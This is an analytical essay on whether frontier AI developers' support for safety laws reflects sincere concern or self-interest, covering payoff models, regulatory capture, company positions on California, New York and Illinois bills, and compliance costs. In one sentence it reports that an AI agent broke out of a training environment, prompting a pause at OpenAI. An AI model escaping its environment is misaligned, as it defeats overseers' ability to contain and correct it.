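If such a company regards a disaster as a loss of 100, and each careless company adds five percentage points to the chance of one, the company subtracts 5 from its result for every careless company, counting itself if it is careless. If instead a single careless company creates a 10% chance of disaster and a second adds nothing, the company subtracts 10 when at least one company is careless.

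| The company's choice | Its rival's choice | Profit only | Each careless company adds 5% risk | One careless company creates the full 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Careless | Careful | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Careless | Careless | 2 | −8 | −8 |

If each careless company adds to the risk, a frightened company should be careful whatever its rival does. When the rival is careless, being careful costs the frightened company 2 commercially but removes an expected loss of 5. If one careless company is enough to create the full risk, the frightened company should be careful only when it expects its rival to be careful too, because slowing down alone would cost it 2 and make nobody safer.

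Anthropic's conditional offers make sense if its rivals would build the same dangerous model a few months later. A developer that believes this has little reason to give up its place, and may think the world is safer with a cautious company in front. Amodei makes this argument about authoritarian states. Anthropic and the critics who tell it to stop therefore disagree partly about a factual question, which is how much danger one company can remove by slowing down.

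The belief that one's own restraint achieves nothing is also convenient. It lets a company keep its revenue with a clear conscience, and almost any competitor in a race could hold it. Amodei says that other developers copy responsible practices. If they do, Anthropic's restraint has effects beyond its own models, which makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on this belief.

### Telling sincere support from self-interested support

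A company sincerely worried about safety and a purely self-interested one may both back a rule that binds everyone. The rule raises the self-interested company's payoff from 2 to 3, and the worried company also escapes the risk of disaster. Support for such a rule is therefore weak evidence of either motive, and is consistent with both Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and Amodei's account of his own reasons.

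A company gives better evidence when it accepts a cost alone, provided the cost exceeds what it gets back. If a delay costs a developer $200 million and a reputation for caution earns it $300 million in sales, a company that cared only about profit would also choose the delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait is weak evidence by this standard, because it restricts only research on future models, and the company can sell the new model from the first day. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the measures to ruin the company.

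OpenAI's pause in September was probably a bigger sacrifice, since it stopped work on the company's best models. But an agent had just broken out of a training environment, and most companies would stop work after that, if only to avoid a lawsuit. A longer pause, when nothing had visibly gone wrong, would be better evidence of how far OpenAI would put safety ahead of its competitive position.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to make such sacrifices. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance shareholders' profits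 against the public benefit, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of its directors. Outside shareholders cannot easily remove managers for moving too slowly, though they can decline to provide the money Anthropic still needs for its computers.

A developer can also show sincerity by supporting a rule that costs it its lead. Slowing every developer by the same proportion keeps the leader in front, but a legal ceiling on capability lets the others catch up once the leader reaches it. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier also burdens the leader most. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's November proposal could therefore have hurt Anthropic, but he had promised in September that coordinated pacing would work "without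 sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI's proposed ceiling would be a better test of sincerity if OpenAI named a number low enough to stop its own next model.

Some of Anthropic's other requests would protect its lead. Willison (2026) notes that the company wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls on China. Both policies may make the world safer, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support them even if they didn't.

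Asking for rules while leaving its own liability intact would also count in a developer's favour. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted to accept cheap rules in return for protection from lawsuits would not ask for this. However, Amodei is defending liability for negligence, not strict liability, which would cost developers more.

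Amodei's past gives some reason to think he is sincere. By his account, he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to protect. But he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller, and he called for slower progress only once it was in the lead. He explains that researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of 2023, so the extra time would have been wasted. This is a good reason, but it doesn't show that he is sincere, because a self-interested leader would give the same one.

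## Supporting weak rules to head off strong ones

Critics who doubt that frontier developers are afraid of their technology argue that the developers would rather have no binding rules at all. When the developers expect a strict law, they endorse a mild one so that legislators will pass it and lose interest in the strict one. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a summary of the companies' public positions, supports part of this account. It finds that every American frontier developer opposes strong regulation to some degree and that some of them support weak laws. Its author suspects that the weak laws achieve very little, but defers to trusted experts who think better of them.

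### How a mild law can prevent a strict one

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that clean up voluntarily to avoid regulation. People who want a law have to organise, hire experts and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would be worth more to them than the campaign costs.

Suppose the residents near a chemical plant could win a pollution law worth $25 million to them by spending $10 million on a campaign. They would gain $15 million overall, so they campaign. But if the plant first voluntarily does a clean-up worth $16 million to them, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. The plant avoids the rest of the clean-up, and the residents are better off too, because they have $16 million instead of $15 million.

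The residents gain because the plant has to offer them at least as much as a campaign would have earned them. They gain only if they can tell what the offer is worth. If they mistake a clean-up worth $2 million for one worth $16 million, they still won't campaign, and they will be $13 million worse off than if they had.

Maxwell and his colleagues also found that companies in the United States cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. So some companies seem to act early when they expect a law.

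With AI, the public is probably like the residents who misjudge the offer. Few voters can tell whether a published safety framework prevents accidents, so a developer might satisfy them with very little.

A company can use a mild law, like a voluntary clean-up, to make a strict law less likely. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $1 billion and has a 40% chance of passing, but the chance falls to 15% if a mild law passes first. The developer's expected cost of the strict law then falls from $400 million to $150 million, so it should support the mild law if complying with that law costs less than $250 million.

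The mild law is worth much less if the strict one was unlikely to pass. If the mild law cut the strict law's chance of passing from 4% to 1.5%, it would be worth only $25 million. A company that only wanted to head off strict laws should therefore support mild ones most strongly when strict ones are close to passing.

A mild law can also make a strict one more likely. Officials learn the subject by administering it, campaigners can quote the incident reports it produces, and legislators have a text to amend. If the mild law raised the chance of the strict one from 40% to 50%, the developer's expected costs would rise by $100 million, and a company trying to avoid regulation should oppose the mild law.

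If a mild law heads off a strict one, every developer benefits, including those that did nothing to support the mild law. Each would rather leave the lobbying to a rival, so silence about a mild law doesn't mean a company opposes it.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked people who work on AI policy what they thought the industry wanted. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States.

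Most of the experts feared weak or absent rules, and some worried about misdirected rules, which pursue some goals and neglect others. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into a business, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

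The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee thought a company may back a rule because a rival's conduct is unpopular.

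The experts in these interviews described what they feared, which may differ from what the companies were doing. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random and approached nobody working for a developer at the time. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most, which may have affected their answers. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts picked agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They spoke before any state had passed a frontier safety law, so they could not judge why developers supported one.

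Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage. They listed 27 tactics and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Many were attempts to shape public debate. In others, companies broke existing laws or stretched their meaning. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

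An "instance" counted in the 249 need not involve a law, since the list of tactics includes hyping a technology and sponsoring events. The researchers do not claim that any tactic changed a law. Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles they had no tactic in common.

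The results also depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from their own collection of articles about capture and 75 from Reuters' coverage around four events in AI policy. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The study is therefore a better guide to the variety of tactics than to how often companies use them.

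Both studies give some support to the view that the industry resists binding rules, but neither tests whether developers endorse mild laws to prevent strict ones. Such a test would have to compare the rules each company supported with those it was likely to face otherwise.

### What the companies supported and opposed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has tracked the developers' positions. The table below relies mainly on its *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) and a later update, *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), and uses other reports for missing entries and for 2026.

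| Rules | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in draft (2022–23) | No known lobbying | Lobbied to weaken it | Lobbied to weaken it | Lobbied to weaken it |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for amendments, then thought it probably worth its costs | Opposed it | Opposed it unless amended | Lobbied against it |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign |
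| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the state to defer to federal and global rules | Opposed it through a trade group | Called it a step in the right direction |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised it, later supported it | Asked for it to match California's law | Opposed it through trade groups | Opposed it through trade groups |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed it | Endorsed it | Opposed it through a trade group | Opposed it through a trade group |

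A trade group's members may not all share its position, so the entries for Google and Meta in the last two rows are less certain than the others. Elon Musk publicly backed SB 1047, though he described it as a tough call, and his company xAI took no public position on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In Europe, the companies tried to avoid strict duties on their general-purpose models. Google wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that build on a model, and Meta wanted an exemption for open-source systems. In 2023, OpenAI argued that a model like GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted it for a particular use. OpenAI also tried to delay transparency requirements and to limit liability for general-purpose models.

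Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in the same year. OpenAI could say that he wanted strict rules only for models more capable than GPT-4. But his licence was only a suggestion at a hearing, while the European law was already well advanced. OpenAI wanted lenience in the rules that were about to bind it while calling for strict rules that were still hypothetical, as one would expect from a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without the burden of complying with it.

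The code of practice describes how a developer can comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Most large developers signed it, though xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Their signatures are weak evidence that they support regulation, because the Act binds them either way.

### Amendments in exchange for support

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to seriously test the companies' stance on regulation. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. OpenAI argued that the bill's safety requirements, including third-party evaluations and incident reports, would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Two years later, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires audits and incident reports.

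Anthropic took a "support if amended" position. The legislature softened key provisions, partly at Anthropic's request, and the company then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain.

A company that would prefer no law can still save money by supporting a bill in exchange for weaker provisions. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $400 million and has a 50% chance of passing. Legislators cut the cost to $100 million in return for the company's support, which raises the chance of passage to 80%. The company's expected cost falls from $200 million to $80 million, even though it has made the law more likely. A company that wanted the law to succeed might offer the same bargain if it thought the original provisions were badly drafted.

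Anthropic's letter is ambiguous for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute calls it cautious support, while *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* treats it as neutral and argues that many people have read too much into it. Anthropic could have endorsed the bill plainly if it wanted the law, but if it only wanted to avoid regulation, it could have kept its amendments and stayed silent or joined the campaign for a veto. Several industry groups campaigned for a veto even after the changes, calling the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to Axios' *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Anthropic's letter made a veto slightly harder to justify, which a company trying to stop the bill would not have wanted.

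### California's law as a ceiling for New York

The defeat of California's strict bill, SB 1047, helped to produce a mild one, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that state legislators concentrated on transparency in 2025 partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input on SB 53, according to Project Liberty (2025). SB 53 left out the most controversial provision of SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called it a "watered-down successor". After Newsom signed SB 53, Edwards (2025) wrote that Big Tech had got exactly what it wanted.

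The companies' resistance to SB 1047 therefore probably weakened the law that followed, SB 53. It is harder to show that anyone endorsed SB 53 to prevent a stricter law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and was still governor, so a strict law had little chance in California whether or not anyone endorsed SB 53.

Most of the industry behaved as if it saw no such threat. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the mild bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Meta called the bill a step towards regulation that balances safety and innovation, in a statement for TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

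OpenAI wrote to Newsom urging California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules and not to add its own requirements. The Future of Life Institute recorded this as no public stance on SB 53, while *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* counts OpenAI as an opponent. The second reading seems more accurate, since SB 53 mostly added requirements.

Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported. The endorsement came late, when the bill had already passed the state Senate and was due to reach the governor in about a week. Late amendments had also made the bill easier for developers to accept, by barring local governments from regulating frontier models and by keeping developers' risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view. Still, Anthropic was siding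 against much of its own industry, and there was no obvious strict bill for it to head off.

New York is a better example of forestalling. OpenAI had not endorsed California's SB 53. Once it became law, however, the company pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align New York's bill with it and go no further, according to Terms.Law (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes how the New York bill lost its audit requirement during months of negotiations in which the industry had great influence.

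In May 2026, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called this strategy "reverse federalism". He told Politico that OpenAI wanted the big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes it as a backup plan that OpenAI adopted because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing.

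OpenAI began to promote state laws as a national model only after it had failed to block them, which fits a strategy of supporting weak rules to head off strong ones. The US Senate rejected a freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That August, OpenAI, Google and Meta were still trying to stop the states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). OpenAI may simply want one set of rules to follow, but it could also have sought that by asking California to match a stricter New York law.

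### Illinois and the push for tougher laws

OpenAI had asked New York to copy California, but in Illinois it endorsed SB 315, including the bill's audit provisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico that he was "pleasantly surprised". Two months later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the Illinois, California and New York laws as part of a common baseline for the country.

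A wish to head off stronger rules could still explain the endorsement if Illinois or another state would otherwise have passed a harsher law. This is possible, because legislators had become more worried about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. But anyone who makes this argument should name the harsher law and show that it had a real chance of passing. Otherwise the theory could explain any endorsement, since one can always imagine a stricter law that a company might have been trying to prevent.

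The trade groups that opposed SB 315 argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. A state senator complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The legislature responded by specifying who may conduct audits and what they must include, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. It also added requirements for the safety framework, protected confidential information, and postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Another amendment made clear that the bill did not let private citizens sue, the Daily Herald reports.

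Anthropic was one of four parties that requested changes, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI. The delay helps developers, but the rules on auditors' qualifications make it harder for developers to hire a lenient auditor. These amendments are therefore weaker evidence of a self-interested bargain than the softening of SB 1047 is.

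After the Illinois bill passed, Anthropic asked other states to go further than the laws of 2025. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. According to Terms.Law, OpenAI wants the states to converge on one standard, while Anthropic wants each new law to add to the last. Both companies took the same position on SB 315.

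Anthropic's position is hard to explain as an attempt to head off stronger rules. A company that had backed a mild law to satisfy legislators would be unlikely to tell them a few months later that the law was inadequate. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* reasonably described Anthropic at the time as basically opposed to regulation beyond transparency. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had endorsed mandatory audits and called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

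Anthropic thinks only the federal government, not the states, should be able to block a model, though Fernandez called this an evolving conversation. A sceptic could say that Anthropic reserves this power for the federal government because Congress rarely passes anything. That suspicion is fair, but Anthropic had just lost sales because of a sudden federal order, so it had reason to expect the federal government to use such a power.

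### Rules that neglect other harms

The experts' fear of misdirected rules suggests that a mild law might also protect developers by taking up a legislature's limited time. A legislature that spends that time on catastrophic risks may neglect harms that affect more people now and would cost developers more to prevent.

WIRED notes that American voters worry more often about losing their jobs, data centres near their homes and what chatbots do to children than about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has published proposals on job losses, and several developers have promised that taxpayers will not pay for data centres. But none of these companies has campaigned for state laws on these subjects as Anthropic has on catastrophic risk. Fernandez replied that Anthropic was eager to work with lawmakers on other issues and already talking to them.

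When California considered bills on AI companions in 2025, parts of the industry opposed them. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, ran advertisements warning that one bill would hurt students and teachers. It spent over $50,000 in three months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills*. The coalition represents investors and start-ups, so its campaign is weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted.

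There is also little sign that frontier safety laws have crowded out other rules. California passed several other AI laws within weeks of SB 53, and Illinois legislators introduced SB 315 as part of a package of eight bills, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Supporting SB 315 would therefore have been a poor way for a developer to distract legislators from other rules.

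### Support that came before the threat

If developers back mild laws to prevent strict ones, their support should increase when strict laws become more likely. Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023 does not fit this pattern well, because no American legislature was then close to passing a law on frontier models. He may have expected one, since ChatGPT had made politicians anxious about AI within a few months. But licensing is itself a strict rule, so a company trying to avoid strict rules would have taken a risk by suggesting it to senators who were asking for ideas.

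The proposed freeze on state AI laws is a cleaner test. It would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years, at no cost to developers. In the earlier example, it would have cut the chance of a strict state law from 40% to almost zero, a reduction worth about $400 million. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium, but Amodei publicly opposed the freeze in June 2025, and Anthropic lobbied against the bill that contained it.

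Amodei's alternative was modest, however. Ars Technica's *In 10 years, all bets are off* explains that he proposed a transparency standard that would codify what the major developers already did and, if Congress adopted it, could replace state laws. The former congressional staffer had told Wei that large companies want something close to this. Amodei gave a different reason for it. He argued that unless a law required developers to keep disclosing their test results, they might stop as their models improved and their commercial incentives changed. Both reasons support the same proposal, which would have placed little extra burden on Anthropic.

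Anthropic's opposition to the freeze is evidence that it wanted some regulation, but it may have wanted only rules that were easy to comply with. Its later support for audits and for a power to block models is better evidence against that possibility, because both go beyond its existing obligations.

Google and Meta fit only half of the theory. They have resisted binding rules, directly or through trade groups, but have rarely endorsed mild ones. Perhaps they thought strict laws were unlikely, or were content to let OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the mild rules. They may also have less to gain from appearing cautious, since both earn most of their money from advertising.

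### Lobbying and election spending

Public endorsements are only a small part of what companies do to influence the law. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the industry. These figures measure access but don't show what the companies asked for.

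Trade groups let a company oppose a bill without doing so publicly. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these groups generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. The researchers also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A record of public positions, like the table above, therefore tends to make the industry look more supportive of regulation than it is.

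Companies and their executives can also spend money on elections. Suppose $100 million of campaign spending cut the chance of the $1 billion law from 40% to 25%. Each developer covered by the law would save $150 million on average, so the spending would be worthwhile even for one company paying alone, and several could share the cost.

In August and September 2025, people in the industry announced three large super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, reportedly had more than $100 million. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Lehane among those involved. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into each of the other two, one for California and one called the American Technology Excellence Project. Birhane and colleagues say this kind of spending is meant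 to promote "industry-friendly policies".

Brockman's politics are not necessarily OpenAI's, but Lehane designed OpenAI's plan for matching state laws and was also involved in a group that spends money to elect opponents of strict state laws. Doing both makes more sense if OpenAI wants a mild standard that nobody exceeds than if it supports the state laws as a first step towards stronger regulation.

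Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If the gift raised the chance of the $1 billion law by two percentage points, it would cost Anthropic another $20 million on average, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to head off regulation. The gift could still serve Anthropic's interests if the candidates it helped passed the particular rules Anthropic prefers, or if it made the company more attractive to customers and recruits.

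## Whether the rules burden small developers more than large ones

If frontier developers support safety laws to hold back competitors, those laws are likely to burden smaller companies more than the leading ones. That burden is easier to check than a motive because it depends on whom each law covers and what it requires.

### Whom the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests to classify developers. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. The Great American AI Act, a federal framework that two House members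 drafted in 2026, also sets its threshold at $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Other legislators have drawn the line elsewhere, as CSIS shows in its comparison of American and European rules.

| Rules | Who bears the main duties | Can they reach a start-up with no revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | No |
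| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models of at least 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the EU designates | Yes |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | Developers that spend over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million a year on all their models | Yes |

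In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the main duties in the state laws cover two companies, while the European duties cover the makers of all eighteen or so models. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, so only the computing test could exempt them.

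The two tests matter most for well-funded start-ups with few customers. WIRED names Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars but earn far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. If one of them trained a model with 10^26 operations while earning $50 million a year, it would be exempt from the main duties in all three states but face the full European ones. An incumbent that wanted to burden such companies would therefore have had reason to support the European law. OpenAI and Google instead lobbied to weaken it, although it would have imposed substantial costs on them too.

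Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a frontier developer below the revenue line must still publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against safety staff. But the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. The rules place no duties on a start-up that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

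### Crossing the $500 million line

With the revenue threshold, the earlier example's company with $100 million in revenue would pay almost none of the $20 million compliance bill. The burden would be heaviest for a company just above the threshold, which would pay about 4% of its revenue.

A growing company would incur that cost all at once. Suppose it has $500 million in annual revenue and keeps 10%, or $50 million, as profit. One more sale would make it a large frontier developer and add $20 million in compliance costs. Its profit would not return to $50 million until its revenue reached $700 million, so a slow-growing company might prefer to stay small. A company that doubled its revenue to $1 billion within the year would make $80 million after compliance costs and would have no reason to limit its growth.

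Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, developers have a little time to prepare for the change. A developer that passed $500 million in June 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty under the Illinois General Assembly's text would begin 90 days later.

Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary. An investor counts as an affiliate only if it controls the developer, so a start-up can take billions from a large company without that company's revenue counting towards the threshold.

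New York and Illinois also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of supervising them. If regulators divided that cost equally, the newest large developer would pay as much as Google, though the sums might still be small. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature estimated that enforcing an earlier draft of SB 53 would cost the state's justice department about $2 million a year. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $400,000, or 0.08% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

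### What compliance might cost

The $20 million figure is invented, and the few published estimates suggest it is much too high. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading chatbots to read a June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart describes the first-year work as effectively one full-time job.

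At $500 an hour, the highest of these estimates comes to $1.4 million, which is less than 0.3% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. The company in the example would need revenue of $514 million, rather than $700 million, to regain its old profit.

Asking chatbots is a crude method, and the highest estimate for later years is almost six times the lowest. Rinehart had tried it before, in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, because official estimates of compliance costs are "notoriously unreliable". Counting staff hours also leaves out auditors' fees and the computing power that safety tests use. On the other hand, the draft was stricter than the law New York eventually passed, because it required outside audits and forbade developers to release unreasonably risky models. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no obvious reason to choose a method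 that made it look cheap.

European estimates are higher, but they are for AI systems rather than the frontier models inside them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one study that puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that puts it at up to €400,000 for some kinds of system. A bill of €400,000 could ruin a small company with one cheap product, but it is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The EU's code of practice for model developers contains no cost estimate, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, and says only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

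### The cheapest way to comply

xAI's barebones safety framework is better evidence of how little the California law can cost, because it is an actual attempt to comply. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but Bullock points out that a company can touch on every one without writing anything meaningful about its approach. Most of xAI's competitors give much more detail. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, so xAI's brevity can't be put down to ignorance of the subject.

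If xAI can comply this way, so can a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue. Most of what Anthropic or OpenAI spends on a detailed framework is therefore voluntary, and a rival doesn't have to match it.

California's law may cost careful developers more than careless ones, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and a detailed framework contains more commitments it could break. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers with short frameworks will also have an advantage in the Illinois audit, because the auditor will have less to check.

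New York's rules may be stricter than California's. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The federal draft would go further by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and having licensed auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. That would probably make the rules more useful, but companies could no longer comply cheaply by writing a minimal framework, so the revenue threshold would matter much more to smaller companies.

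### Evidence from data protection law

Researchers have had little time to measure the state laws' effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. It recorded which outside technology vendors each site used, such as advertising networks and services that measure traffic. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated on a standard index. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

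The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Because the law took effect for almost every European site on the same day, the study mainly compares the same sites before and after. This method works well for detecting a sudden drop within a week, but less well for measuring changes over several months, when other things were changing too.

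Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implied that, in the long run, people would use apps about a third less and that the benefit they got from apps, beyond what they paid, would also fall by about a third. That last estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and none of these figures includes the value of the privacy users gained.

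The app study is a poor guide to the state AI laws. The GDPR applies to a student who writes an app as well as to Google, with only minor exemptions for small companies. An app can cost very little to make, so even a modest legal bill may stop someone from launching it. By contrast, *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of an early draft of the California bill, cites an estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A company that can pay that will rarely be deterred by $1.4 million in paperwork. The study is still a good warning of what could happen if legislators applied the same duties to every company that trains or adapts a model.

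The website study may be more informative, because website operators themselves dropped the small vendors. Operators can be held responsible for what their vendors do with visitors' data, and well-known vendors probably seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise ask for a published safety framework and an audit report. A small developer exempt from the law would have neither, and would have to pay for them or lose the customer. A revenue threshold therefore can't fully protect small developers from the cost of rules that apply only to large ones.

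### Start-ups that build on other companies' models

Most AI start-ups build products on models trained by others rather than training frontier models themselves. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on such models. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adapts it with a little extra training should fall outside both laws.

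The rules could still burden these start-ups indirectly, if developers raised their prices or imposed stricter terms on customers. At the costs that Rinehart reports, the effect on prices would be too small to notice. Stricter terms could matter more, because a developer that has promised to prevent misuse might cut off a small security company whose legitimate work looks like hacking, while giving a large customer an account manager and an exemption.

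Some abandoned provisions would have affected smaller companies more directly. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check the identity of customers training large models. An early version of the RAISE Act covered models that were trained on a larger model's outputs and cost at least $5 million in computing, but New York removed that provision. CSIS suspects that legislators had DeepSeek in mind. The provision would have mainly affected companies trying to catch up cheaply, rather than the leading developers.

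### Open-weight developers who cannot recall a model

An open-weight developer cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded, so SB 1047's shutdown requirement raised fears that it would amount to a ban on publishing weights. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

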